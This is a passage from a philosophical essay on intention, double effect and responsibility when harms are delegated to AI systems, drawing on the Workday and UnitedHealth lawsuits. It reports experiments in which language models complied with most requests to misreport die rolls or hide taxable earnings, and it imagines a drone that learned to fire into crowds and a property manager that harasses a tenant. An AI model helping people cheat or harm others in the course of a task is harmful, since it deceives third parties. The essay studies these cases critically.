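But people normally accept what they write in their address books. If a prankster changes an address in a woman's book, she may end up on the wrong street without having decided to go there. Nobody in the army had accepted the drone's way of clearing roads, so calling the drone's choice the army's intention seems premature. Diamantis's proposal may still be good legal policy, since it would stop companies from escaping liability by replacing people with algorithms. As a moral theory, it is more plausible once an organisation has learned how its system works and decided to keep it.

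### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit tests some of these ideas on a real company. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discriminating by race, age and disability. Rita Lin, the federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), had to assume his factual allegations were true when deciding which claims could go ahead, so her order does not settle whether the software discriminates.

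Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but earlier rulings had established that knowing a policy harms a group is not the same as intending to discriminate. Double effect makes the same distinction. Mobley may ask to restore these claims if he finds evidence of intent.

She allowed his claims of disparate impact, which do not require any bad intention. For these, an applicant has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significantly worse outcome for a protected group. American law can therefore deal with a company whose members have no plan to discriminate, without having to find that the company had an intention of its own.

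Workday argued that it was only a software vendor. Lin held that it could be liable as the employers' agent. In law, an agent is someone who carries out tasks on another's behalf, so the term does not imply that the software has a mind. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants. By contrast, an employer who uses a spreadsheet to remove everyone over 40 has handed nothing over to the spreadsheet's maker, because the employer has made the decision. Lin thought it made no difference whether a vendor screens applicants with people or with artificial intelligence.

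At the hearing, Lin asked about a vendor who knowingly supplies a tool that rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college, to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would be liable for intentional discrimination only if it knew. Lin concluded that unless vendors can be liable as agents, apparently nobody would be liable for it. The vendor is like the mother who supplied the laudanum, and the employers are like the boy who gave it to the baby. But as with the innocent agent rule, holding the vendor liable would not supply an intention if the vendor didn't know what the tool had learned either.

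The case has grown since then. Lin provisionally allowed applicants with age claims to join together in May 2025, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). HR Dive reports that she rejected Workday's argument that the federal law against age discrimination does not cover job applicants. In June 2026, she let applicants pursue claims under California law and a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as gaps in their employment (CNA's *Workday must face California lawsuit over AI bias in job screening tools*). In the same month, a judge ruled that attorney–client privilege protects Workday's data from testing its software for bias, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Those data might show what Workday knew, but by Lin's reasoning that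 knowledge would not be enough to prove intent.

In September, the applicants asked Lin to let them sue on behalf of a class that could include millions of people. They rely on disparate impact, so they don't necessarily need to prove intentional discrimination, as lawyers explain in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Lin to refuse and to break up the group of applicants with age claims. In its brief, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer sets up the tools differently and makes its own decisions, and that the tools assess applicants only on their qualifications. Lin plans to hear the class request in March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

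Workday's defence also raises a difficulty for Diamantis. If a screening tool is part of a company's mind, it is unclear whether that company is Workday, which supplies it, or the employer, which sets it up and acts on its results. The same tool could be part of hundreds of corporate minds at once.

### What group intention adds, and whom it might excuse

The idea of a group intention is most useful when an organisation's procedures select a harm because it serves the organisation's goal, and keep doing so whoever is in charge. Suppose an army tests several drones. Those that fire into crowds get 90 convoys in 100 through, because the crowds run away, while those that hold their fire get only 60 through. The testing unit, which doesn't buy the drones, records the reason in a report. The purchasing office never reads the report, but its rules require it to buy whichever drone has the best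 record, so every year the army buys drones that shoot at crowds. If crowds stopped running away, these drones would lose their advantage and the army would have no reason to prefer them.

Each officer may have been careless, but carelessness doesn't account for the army's reliance on injuries. The army's records show that the drones succeed by injuring people, and the army selects them for that success under its own rules. It seems reasonable to say that the army is using the injuries as a means. Unlike a drone that cannot reject its learned goal for being wrong, the army can also require the purchasing office to read the tests, or change the rules so that a drone that shoots bystanders cannot be selected. The army could therefore obey a prohibition on intending harm.

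Members might still use the group's intention as an excuse, as McMahan's competent pilot could. Amir may say that the board chose the growth plan and he had only one vote, although he knew how the plan worked and wanted it to work that way. A fine might then fall mainly on shareholders who had never heard of the plan. Managers could also keep reports away from decision-makers so that no individual seems to have a guilty plan. This comes close to agency laundering, which means obscuring one's responsibility for a decision by presenting it as the product of a technical process. On a dual perspective like Zohar's, Amir fails the intention condition because of his own plan, whether or not the firm fails it too.

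Neither the company nor the army had a group intention to hurt anyone in the original shooting at the market. Nobody had recorded that the drone cleared roads by shooting people, and no procedure had chosen the drone for that reason. The army's position would be different if it had the report on the market incident in its files the next time it bought drones and still chose whichever model got the most convoys through.

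## Does delegating to a machine remove an intention or only hide it?

The operator who launched the convoy drone would probably feel less responsible for the injuries at the market than if she had fired into the crowd herself, and others might blame her less too. Neither fact shows whether she intended the injuries. A terror bomber still intends to kill the children if he feels no guilt, or if he persuades everyone that his bombsight was faulty. A careful driver who hits a child may feel terrible and face his neighbours' anger without having intended any harm. Delegating to a machine can affect how responsible people feel, how responsible they look and what they intend, but evidence about one of these is often poor evidence about the others.

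### The moral buffer

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns designers of weapons and medical systems that an interface can become a moral buffer, distancing people from their own acts. Her examples include missiles that troops can fire from over 1,000 miles away, newer weapons that they can redirect in flight within minutes, and a military planning tool whose help feature is a picture of a cheerful dog. She also discusses APACHE, which hospitals use to predict when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but Cummings fears that overworked staff will come to follow it automatically and tell themselves that the computer decided to turn off the life support.

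The dog might make a planner less uneasy about a strike, but it wouldn't change the strike's purpose. Cummings quotes the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who thought a bombardier could know his weapons would cause suffering and death without feeling anything about it. In Milgram's experiments, people believed they were giving someone electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, but only 35 per cent refused when the victim was somewhere else. Distance made it easier to obey, but those who obeyed had the same purpose in both cases.

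Automation can also affect people's intentions by changing what they believe. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a simulated engine fire in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist. Presumably the pilots who followed the advice meant to shut down the burning engine, so they had no intention to disable a good one that the checklist could have hidden.

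Jovchevski and colleagues think operators are negligent if they follow a machine without looking at readily available evidence against its advice. Operators who see that evidence and follow the machine anyway commit a different fault by deferring to it when they should use their own judgement. Neither fault requires an intention to cause harm. This account does not cover operators who have no time to check, so Jovchevski and colleagues regard the reported use of Lavender as misuse of a system.

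A machine can also affect people's sense of responsibility by narrowing their choices. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 participants to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each time, a screen showed six possible actions, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system let some participants choose any of the six and limited others to four, two or one. In the last situation every action led to a crash, so everyone experienced at least one failure.

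Participants with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, but there was no significant difference among those three groups. The one-option group's feeling may have been accurate, rather than a sign of a moral buffer in Cummings's sense, because they did have less control. They could reject the option, but that would not have saved the drone, and participants rejected every action in less than 2 per cent of decisions.

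It is also unclear whether the participants passed any responsibility on to the machine. According to the abstract, their views of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results include a significant difference between those with one option and those with six. In any case, the participants were trying to prevent crashes, so what they felt after one could not reveal a hidden purpose.

### Agency laundering and the moral crumple zone

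*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) is about agency laundering, in which people hide their responsibility behind a technical process. Suppose a headteacher wants to get rid of an outspoken teacher. She buys software that scores her staff, sets it to weigh parents' complaints heavily because she knows he has had many, and dismisses whoever scores lowest. She is responsible for the decision because she chose the software and its settings, but she tells him that his score left her no choice. This obscures her responsibility, because he and his union will now argue about the formula instead of her motives. If she had announced that she chose the formula to dismiss him, she would have used the same process without laundering her agency.

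The headteacher intends to dismiss the teacher whether or not she hides that intention. But people can also launder their agency by blaming a machine for harm they never intended. For example, a bank manager who carelessly approves a bad lending rule may blame the computer when it turns away good customers. We can tell that he is avoiding blame, but not whether he planned the outcome or made a mistake.

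Blaming a machine seems to work to some extent. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports experiments using scenarios of apparently racially biased decisions in courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible if an AI system had contributed to the decision, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in such matters. But advice from another person reduced the blame by about as much, so the effect may not be specific to machines.

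A machine can also make someone look more responsible than she is. Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if she had little control over what happened. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone on board. Cummings attributes this to a badly designed display, which did not show how fast the airliner was climbing or descending. The controllers had to work that out in their heads or on scratch pads during combat, and they thought the airliner was descending towards them when it was climbing away. Blaming only the controllers would treat them as a crumple zone. The convoy drone's operator could easily be blamed in the same way, because she was watching when it fired and the people who trained it were not.

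### The die-roll experiments

If people use machines to avoid admitting what they want, they should behave worse when a machine lets them get it without asking for it outright. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments, reported in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. The experiments had more than 8,000 participants in total, according to a press release of the same title from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development.

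In the first experiments, each participant saw the results of ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for every point reported. Some participants reported the numbers themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a machine. One group of delegators wrote rules that specified what the machine should report for each number. Another group chose one of three sets of training examples: honest reports, reports that were sometimes too high, or reports of nothing but sixes. The remaining delegators set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

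About 95 per cent of people were honest when they reported the numbers themselves. The figure fell to about 75 per cent for those who wrote rules, 50 per cent for those who chose training examples and 15 per cent for those who set the dial. In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were similar to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues explain this by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule that reports twos as sixes has to spell out the lie, which someone who turns a dial towards profit can avoid.

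In later experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a person and some for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. But the machines were much more likely to comply with requests for full cheating. Meta's Llama 3.3 did so 79 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 98 per cent of the time. Human agents complied with only 42 per cent of such requests, according to the Max Planck Institute, even though they could earn a bonus for complying.

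The difference also appeared in a tax game, in which participants could hide their earnings from a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 complied with 61 per cent of requests to declare nothing, and human agents with 26 per cent. Köbis and colleagues reduced the models' compliance by adding warnings. The most effective warning came at the end of the user's instructions and specifically prohibited misreporting in that task. Vaguer reminders about honesty worked less well, and some cheating usually remained.

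These four models came out in 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates may not hold for the models people use now. The findings about rules, training examples and the dial are less likely to be out of date, because they are about what people chose.

### Vague goals and wilful blindness

Turning the dial towards profit could increase earnings only by making the machine lie, because the machine had no control over the die. Ten honest reports earn 35 cents on average, since the average roll is 3.5, while ten reports of six earn 60 cents. Someone who understood this and turned the dial to get more money was relying on the lies. If he had learned that the machine would report truthfully at every setting, he would have had no reason to prefer profit. By Kamm's Counterfactual Test, he intended the lies as a means.

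Some participants may not have thought this through, and may have taken the dial to be part of a game or supposed that the machine had a legitimate way to do better. These explanations are harder to believe for those who chose the training examples made up of sixes, because when Köbis and colleagues asked a separate group what a machine would learn from each set, the most common answers were correct.

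The experimenters randomly assigned people to use the dial or report for themselves, so the two groups should have been about equally honest to begin with. Most of those who turned the dial would therefore probably have told the truth if they had reported for themselves. If many of them did intend the lies, the dial made a dishonest plan easier to adopt rather than hiding one they would have had anyway. A moral buffer can have the same effect. Feeling less responsible is different from not intending a harm, but it may lead people to intend harms they would otherwise have avoided.

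Hoping for a result is also different from intending it. Suppose a nephew sends his rich uncle out to close the car windows and hopes that lightning will strike him. If the nephew would have sent him even without that hope, he does not intend his uncle's death.

Someone who gives a machine a vague goal can intend a type of harm without knowing the details, just as a man who poisons a village well intends to kill without knowing who will drink from it. Suppose a landlord wants a tenant with a low, fixed rent to leave. He tells an automated property manager to have the flat empty by June, and he words the goal loosely because he hopes it will harass the tenant. The landlord intends the harassment, even if he doesn't know whether it will involve midnight phone calls or a broken boiler. But if he worded the goal loosely only because he was in a hurry, he may have been careless without intending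 any harassment.

The case is harder if the landlord doesn't care how the flat becomes empty and would be just as happy if the property manager paid the tenant to move. If he knows that it will harass the tenant when money fails, he is like a burglar who carries a gun in case the owner wakes up. The burglar hopes not to shoot anyone, but shooting is part of his plan. If the landlord has no idea what the property manager might do, harassment is not part of his plan, though he should have found out.

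Many people who delegate to a machine will suspect what it is going to do and prefer not to know. Lawyers call this wilful blindness. For example, a courier paid a surprisingly large fee to drive a car across a border may suspect that there are drugs in the boot and decide not to look. Courts can treat him as if he had known, much as the judges in *Quoine* treated people who shut their eyes to the obvious.

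A commander who refuses to read a drone's test reports may not intend the harm he avoids learning about, and the same is true of a courier who avoids finding out that his car contains drugs. If the courier would earn the same fee for driving an empty car, he isn't relying on the drugs. The landlord who hopes for harassment is different because his plan depends on it.

We could tell whether the landlord was counting on harassment or merely tolerating the risk of it by seeing how he reacts if he learns, without having asked, that the property manager will only ever make polite offers of money. A landlord who merely tolerated the risk will be relieved or indifferent, while one who was counting on harassment will look for a less scrupulous property manager. We would learn less from his refusing an offer to tell him exactly what the property manager will do. Refusing suggests that he suspects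 something bad, but a landlord with either attitude might refuse for that reason.

Köbis and colleagues observed something like this in a supplementary experiment, in which participants saw agents' past reports of die rolls before choosing one. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Because they had seen the reports, they could not claim ignorance as easily as those who used the dial. Like the commander who sends the convoy drone out again because of its better record, they chose an agent for what its wrongdoing achieved.

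In the original market incident, the commander did not suspect how the drone would clear the road, so he was not wilfully blind. Suppose instead that he had heard rumours about its methods, and had told it only to get the trucks through because he could not bring himself to order an attack on a crowd. Then the vague order would have been his way of ordering the attack. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let people easily claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions. If the drone had prompted the commander to allow or forbid firing near bystanders, he would have had to decide, and there would be a record of his decision.

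### The nH Predict lawsuit

A lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth Group raises similar questions about a real organisation. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company, accusing it of using a tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off payment for elderly people's care after they left hospital. The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers offer as an alternative to the government's own insurance for the elderly. The UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth developed the tool, which estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing them with about six million others in a database.

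One of the patients was Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

The families allege that the company knew the tool had a 90 per cent error rate and kept using it because it knew that only about 0.2 per cent of patients would appeal, according to CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*. The 90 per cent figure is the proportion of appealed denials, not of all denials, that patients succeeded in overturning. If the company denied 1,000 claims, a 0.2 per cent appeal rate would mean two appeals. Even if both succeeded, we would know little about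 the other 998 denials, since patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that only its medical directors do, and that staff use the tool to suggest what care patients should receive and to help families plan (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In an August 2026 court filing, it called the central allegation false (UnitedHealth Group, *Defendants' Motion to Amend*, 2026).

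In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides them. The remaining two, for breach of contract and of a related duty of good faith, depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents about whether its subsidiary designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, what savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. The order does not settle whether the tool in fact decides coverage.

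Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, the patients have until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of a larger class, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027. These dates may change because the court extended another deadline in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September and asked both sides to propose new dates for the rest. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

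If the allegations are true, UnitedHealth presented the work of software as its doctors' decisions. This reverses the usual form of agency laundering, in which someone attributes their own decision to software, as the headteacher did. The medical directors would also be in a moral crumple zone, because patients would blame them for decisions they had hardly made.

### Whether denied care would be a means or a side effect

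Suppose UnitedHealth did use the tool to save money. Refusing to pay for care would then be a means of saving, but the effect on patients' health would not. Lokken's family paid for his care, and the company saved as much as it would have if he had gone without. The plan would have worked equally well if a charity had paid for every patient. The company might even lose money when patients got worse, since it could have to pay for their next hospital stay.

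An 82-year-old man recovering from a back fracture died after a fall at home. His son, one of the plaintiffs, says the company had repeatedly cut off his father's rehabilitation, according to Skilled Nursing News' *Lawsuit Against UnitedHealth Over AI-Based Denials of Post-Acute Care Moves Ahead* (2025). On this account of the company's purpose, the man's death would have been a side effect.

The patients' financial losses are different because, if the company owes a patient a month of care and keeps the money, its saving and the patient's loss are the same event described in two ways. However we solve the problem of closeness, it is hard to imagine a harm closer to an intended means than this.

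It is less obvious whether the company would have intended its denials to be wrong. An accurate tool could save money by ending care that patients no longer needed, and an insurer that wanted only this would regard mistakes as unfortunate side effects. We could ask whether the company would have accepted a tool that never made mistakes at the same price. If it would have refused because such a tool would make it pay for more care, it was relying on the mistakes as a means of saving money. The documents about expected savings might help settle this, since a forecast that depended on ending care that doctors considered necessary would be strong evidence of a bad intention.

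The claim about appeals, if true, would also be important evidence. The families say UnitedHealth believed that elderly patients lacked the knowledge and resources to appeal. A denial saves the company no money if the patient overturns it, so a plan to profit from wrongful denials would depend on most patients giving up. Their difficulty in appealing would then be part of the plan. The families also allege that the company approves any appeal that reaches a late stage so that nobody completes the process. UnitedHealth had argued that the court should dismiss the case because the appeals process had not been completed.

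The other public evidence is less decisive. The court's discovery order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's rate of denying such claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. An insurer that had previously paid for too much care might show the same change. Thubron's *UnitedHealthcare accused of using AI that denies critical medical care coverage* quotes the executive in charge of naviHealth asking of people in nursing homes, "how do we get them out as soon as possible?" He may have been thinking of costs or may have believed that people recover better at home.

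The health news site STAT reported that internal documents set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length the tool predicted, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. One per cent of a 19-day stay is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient rather than to an average, it would have left doctors almost no room to disagree. But the target alone doesn't show what the managers who chose it wanted. Managers who trusted the predictions might have thought they were preventing waste. If the managers instead knew that the predictions were often too short, and chose the target because it would make staff end care early, they intended patients to lose care they were entitled to, even if they never told anyone to deny a valid claim.

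Even if every injury was a side effect, double effect would not excuse the company. Refusing to pay what one has promised is wrong in itself, so it fails Mangan's first condition, that the act be good or at least neutral. The refusal also seems disproportionate, because saving money is a poor reason for an insurer to leave a sick 91-year-old without care that his plan covers.

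## Does shared agency make the intention condition impossible to meet or impossible to fail?

In the original market incident, the engineers, the commander, the operator and the army all meet the intention condition. If the drone has no intentions, whether it meets the condition depends on how we read it. Mangan requires "that the good effect and not the evil effect be intended", which combines a requirement to intend the good effect with a prohibition on intending the bad one. If we insist on the requirement, a machine without intentions can't meet the condition, because it never intends anything good. If only the prohibition matters, it can't fail, because it never intends anything bad either.

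A person can intend the good effect of an act without intending the harm he foresees. Mangan gives the biblical example of Eleazar, a soldier who fights his way to an elephant that he believes is carrying the enemy king. He goes underneath and stabs it, foreseeing that it will fall and kill him. He intends to destroy the king but not to die.

The condition requires an agent to intend the good effect and not the bad one. Eleazar intended only the good effect, so he meets it. A machine without intentions intends neither effect, so it fails the condition whatever it does. If the condition required only that the agent not intend the bad effect, the machine would meet it whatever it did. Either way, the drone gets the same verdict for shooting bystanders to clear the road as for shooting at gunmen and hitting bystanders with fragments. If a means has to be part of somebody's plan, Mangan's third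 condition, which forbids using the bad effect as a means, does not distinguish these incidents either.

### The requirement and the prohibition

Taken literally, Mangan's wording requires the agent to intend the good effect, so a machine without intentions always fails. Applied to machines in general, this would be absurd. An airbag that saves a driver's life and breaks her wrist does not intend to save her, but nobody would conclude that double effect forbids airbags. We would ask about the intentions of the engineers, who wanted to save lives and accepted that some drivers would be hurt.

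There is also a reason to relax the requirement for people. McMahan discusses a case of Scanlon's in which a woman saves the life of a man she hates. She does it only because his death would enrich his heir, her political opponent. Her reason is unattractive, but surely she may save him. McMahan concludes that those who think intentions matter need only forbid people from acting for a wrongful reason, not require them to act for the right one. Similarly, a guard who protects a convoy only for the wages does nothing wrong.

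McMahan's proposal to relax the requirement in this way is about people. A person who acts without a wrongful reason still has some acceptable reason for acting, but a machine without intentions has no reason at all. Such a machine would always pass the relaxed condition, so we can't infer from its passing how it treats anyone.

Sherry Colb's version of the doctrine requires only that a permissible intention could plausibly explain a proportionate harm, which can make the condition too easy for people to meet as well. According to Dorf on Law, she was responding to critics who doubt that we can or should distinguish sharply between intended and foreseen harms. Someone who gives a machine a broad goal will nearly always have a permissible explanation available, because broad goals serve many purposes. The landlord who told an automated property manager to have a flat empty by June might have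 wanted to repair the roof. His instruction therefore meets the intention part of Colb's test even though he was hoping for harassment, and the test could rule it out only if the harm were disproportionate.

### Four ways to apply the condition

When several people and a machine bring about a harm, we can apply the intention condition in at least four ways:

- We can assess only the one who acts, meaning whoever or whatever takes the last step that causes the harm.
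- We can assess every contributor, and say that the undertaking fails if any of them fails.
- We can assess the author of the plan, the person whose purpose the others were carrying out.
- We can assess the group, going by its decisions and by what the people in charge of it know.

The table shows how these readings apply to three cases. In the first, McMahan's commander sends the competent pilot, who wants to kill the children. The second is the original market incident. In the third, the landlord words his goal vaguely, hoping it will lead to harassment, and the property manager telephones the tenant every night until he leaves. Machines are assumed to have no intentions, and only people count as contributors. A pass means only that the case meets the intention condition, so the act may still be disproportionate or careless.

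| Whom we assess | McMahan's two pilots | The convoy drone | The landlord's vague goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the one who acts | Fails | Breaks the requirement, obeys the prohibition | Breaks the requirement, obeys the prohibition |
| Every contributor | Fails because of the pilot | Passes | Fails because of the landlord |
| The author of the plan | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The group | Passes | Passes | No group to assess |

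Assessing only the intention of the one who acts works well for the pilot, who knows what he is doing and why. When a machine takes the last step, this reading makes the intention condition either impossible to meet or impossible to fail. It also leaves out the landlord, the only person in his case who wanted anything bad to happen.

The verdicts change if machines can have intentions in the functional sense that Ward and colleagues define. The drone can then meet or fail the intention condition, depending on why it fires. This avoids the dilemma, but it applies the condition to something that may have no duty to meet it, and it still leaves the landlord unassessed.

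If we assess every contributor, the raid in McMahan's example fails the condition, although McMahan thinks the commander may order it. He judges the commander and the pilot separately, whereas this reading combines the two verdicts into one. This makes the condition very hard to meet in a large undertaking. Suppose 200 people contribute to a raid, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in order to kill civilians. The chance that none of them does is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Most such raids would therefore fail the condition, perhaps because of a mechanic whose intention had no effect on where the bombs fell.

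The requirement to intend the good effect also causes trouble even if everyone involved is human and well-meaning. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that a weapon's developers might buy software from another project, such as one for driverless cars. The software's programmers might not know that anyone had put it in a weapon. If the convoy drone contained such software, they would have contributed to the mission without intending any convoy to arrive. They would fail the requirement without having done anything wrong. So if we insist that every contributor intend the good effect, shared agency can make the condition practically impossible to meet.

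If we assess the intention of the plan's author, the raid meets the intention condition, because the commander wanted to destroy a military facility. The competent pilot also meets it, unless we add that the raid is part of his own plan too. Dombrovszki might not want to add that, and suggests that commanders may only need to give their orders with the right intention, since they are responsible for what their soldiers do. But that would remove the objection to a pilot who uses a lawful order as an opportunity to kill children.

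On this reading, the convoy drone case meets the intention condition because the commander's plan did not include the injuries. As machines choose more of the means, people's plans will contain fewer means, and so fewer harmful ones. Someone who specifies only a good end, and never considers how the machine will reach it, cannot fail the condition. People can still fail it, as the landlord does by counting on harassment, but it becomes easier to meet as they delegate more.

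On the group reading, McMahan's raid passes the intention condition because the air force decided to bomb the facility, not the hospital. The market incident passes because nobody in charge of the army knew what the drone had learned. The reading doesn't apply to the landlord, since one man and his software are not an organisation. If a company owned the flat and one of its managers had secretly worded the goal the same way, the company would pass, because the manager's hope was not its policy. An organisation can fail this test, but only once the people in charge have the relevant knowledge.

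We can avoid both halves of the dilemma by asking each person separately whether he intended the harm, and asking only those who chose the undertaking whether they intended the good effect. The commander then passes, the competent pilot and the landlord fail, and the programmers of the driverless car have not violated the condition. Shared agency therefore makes the condition neither impossible to meet nor impossible to fail. But everyone still passes in the market incident, even though people were hurt there because hurting them was useful.

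### The responsibility gap

This problem is easy to confuse with the responsibility gap. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the makers and operators of learning machines cannot in principle predict what the machines will do, and so cannot be responsible for it. He thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

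Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed what we would normally call a war crime, and argues by eliminating the candidates. As Dombrovszki summarises the argument, the machine cannot understand what it has done, and nobody can punish it in a meaningful way. The programmers do not know what a learning program will do, and they work in teams whose members rarely understand the whole system. The commander may know even less. If none of them is responsible, using the weapon violates what Sparrow regards as a basic condition of fighting a just war, that someone be responsible for the deaths.

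Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, gives the gap a definition. It occurs when three things are true:

1. A "merely minimal agent", which can form beliefs and act but cannot be responsible, does something.
2. Nobody is responsible for it.
3. If a human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

He then argues that the commander can be responsible after all. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs soldiers who were trying to surrender. Those who believe in the gap say the commander had no control over the bombing.

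Himmelreich accepts, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control. On his demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if he gave the order and would not occur if he didn't. The commander controls whether there is a drone in the region that may bomb someone, so he controls the risk. He does not control the bombing of those particular soldiers, because in some similar situations the drone would have bombed someone else or nobody.

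To show that this can be enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who switches on a machine that will kill one of two people at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but he is plainly responsible, partly because he controls whether either of them dies. Similarly, the convoy drone's commander did not control whether these people at this market were hurt, since the crowd might have gone home early, but he did control whether an armed drone that might hurt somebody flew past.

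Someone might object that the commander should be responsible for the particular deaths as well as for the risk. Himmelreich replies that we intuit clearly that the commander has to answer for something, but much less clearly exactly what. Some other philosophers would reply that people can be responsible for how things turn out even when luck decides it. Others would trace responsibility back to an earlier act the person controlled, as we might with a drunk driver who could no longer steer but could have refused the drink. All of these views allow the commander to be responsible.

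This convincingly answers the claim about control, but Himmelreich deliberately focuses on control and does not offer a complete theory of responsibility. Matthias's argument also concerns what people can know. A commander who could not have known that a drone might hurt bystanders would have a much better excuse than one who knew the risk but could not predict the details.

Even a complete answer about responsibility would not solve the problem about intention. The commander in the drone case wanted to hit legitimate targets, whereas the killer had a bad intention. Himmelreich recognises this difference and adds another example. The head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, which everyone knows is dangerous, and the climber and a ranger die. The team's head has to answer for taking the risk, although he wanted the opposite of what happened, and he is blameworthy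 if he was reckless or negligent. The example works because people can be responsible for harms they did not intend, so it shows how somebody could be responsible for the market incident but cannot show that anybody intended the injuries.

Someone can also intend to cause harm without being responsible for it. Suppose a man takes a new medicine that nobody could have known would make him delusional, and he kills a neighbour whom he believes to be a demon. He intends to kill, but he may not be responsible, and perhaps nobody else is either. Philosophers therefore need one argument to close the responsibility gap and another to show that somebody failed the intention condition.

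Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by dividing responsibility through the chain of command, among a weapon's creators and their military and civilian superiors. The proposal is sensible for the convoy drone, but dividing blame for carelessness among more people does not make the harm intended.

### The sceptical conclusion

Perhaps double effect does not apply to a harm that nobody planned. A sceptic who holds this view would treat the market incident as a matter of risk and negligence, and would ask how likely the drone was to hurt people, how important the convoy was, and what precautions the engineers and the commander should have taken. It would not matter whether the injuries were a means or a side effect for the drone.

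Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap would cover animals, because they too can act without being responsible, and this makes him doubt that such gaps are always a moral problem. His point helps the sceptic, because being used as a means is not always a moral problem either. A bear that eats a hiker literally uses him as a means but does not wrong him. If a park ranger carelessly left a gate open, she wronged the hiker by exposing him to danger, and her fault is the same whether the bear attacked from hunger or fear.

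We do not excuse people for being indifferent, but we can still excuse a machine for being blind to moral reasons. McMahan imagines a man who could easily save a stranger but gains nothing by it and does not care whether she lives. We still say that he ought to save her. McMahan's explanation is that the man has failed to think about his reasons in a way he is capable of. That explanation does not apply to a drone that lacks this capability.

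Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, come close to this kind of scepticism in reply to Sparrow. They defend the use of some autonomous weapons without relying on the claim that these weapons do more good than harm overall. They also deny that responsibility is the crucial moral question, much as the sceptic denies that intention is the crucial question about harms nobody planned.

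A sceptic can also borrow Judith Jarvis Thomson's general objection to double effect. Suppose a pilot asks whether he may bomb a military facility beside a children's hospital. It would be strange, she thinks, to tell him to look inward to find out what he would be intending. The advice would be even less useful to the convoy drone's commander, who would find only a wish to protect the convoy and would have done better to look at the drone's test results. McMahan replies that people do not normally judge whether an act is permissible by inspecting their own intentions, because they usually settle whether it is permissible before deciding what to do. This is a good defence of the doctrine in the pilot's case, but it doesn't help the commander, since no intention he might have formed or given up would have revealed what the drone had learned.

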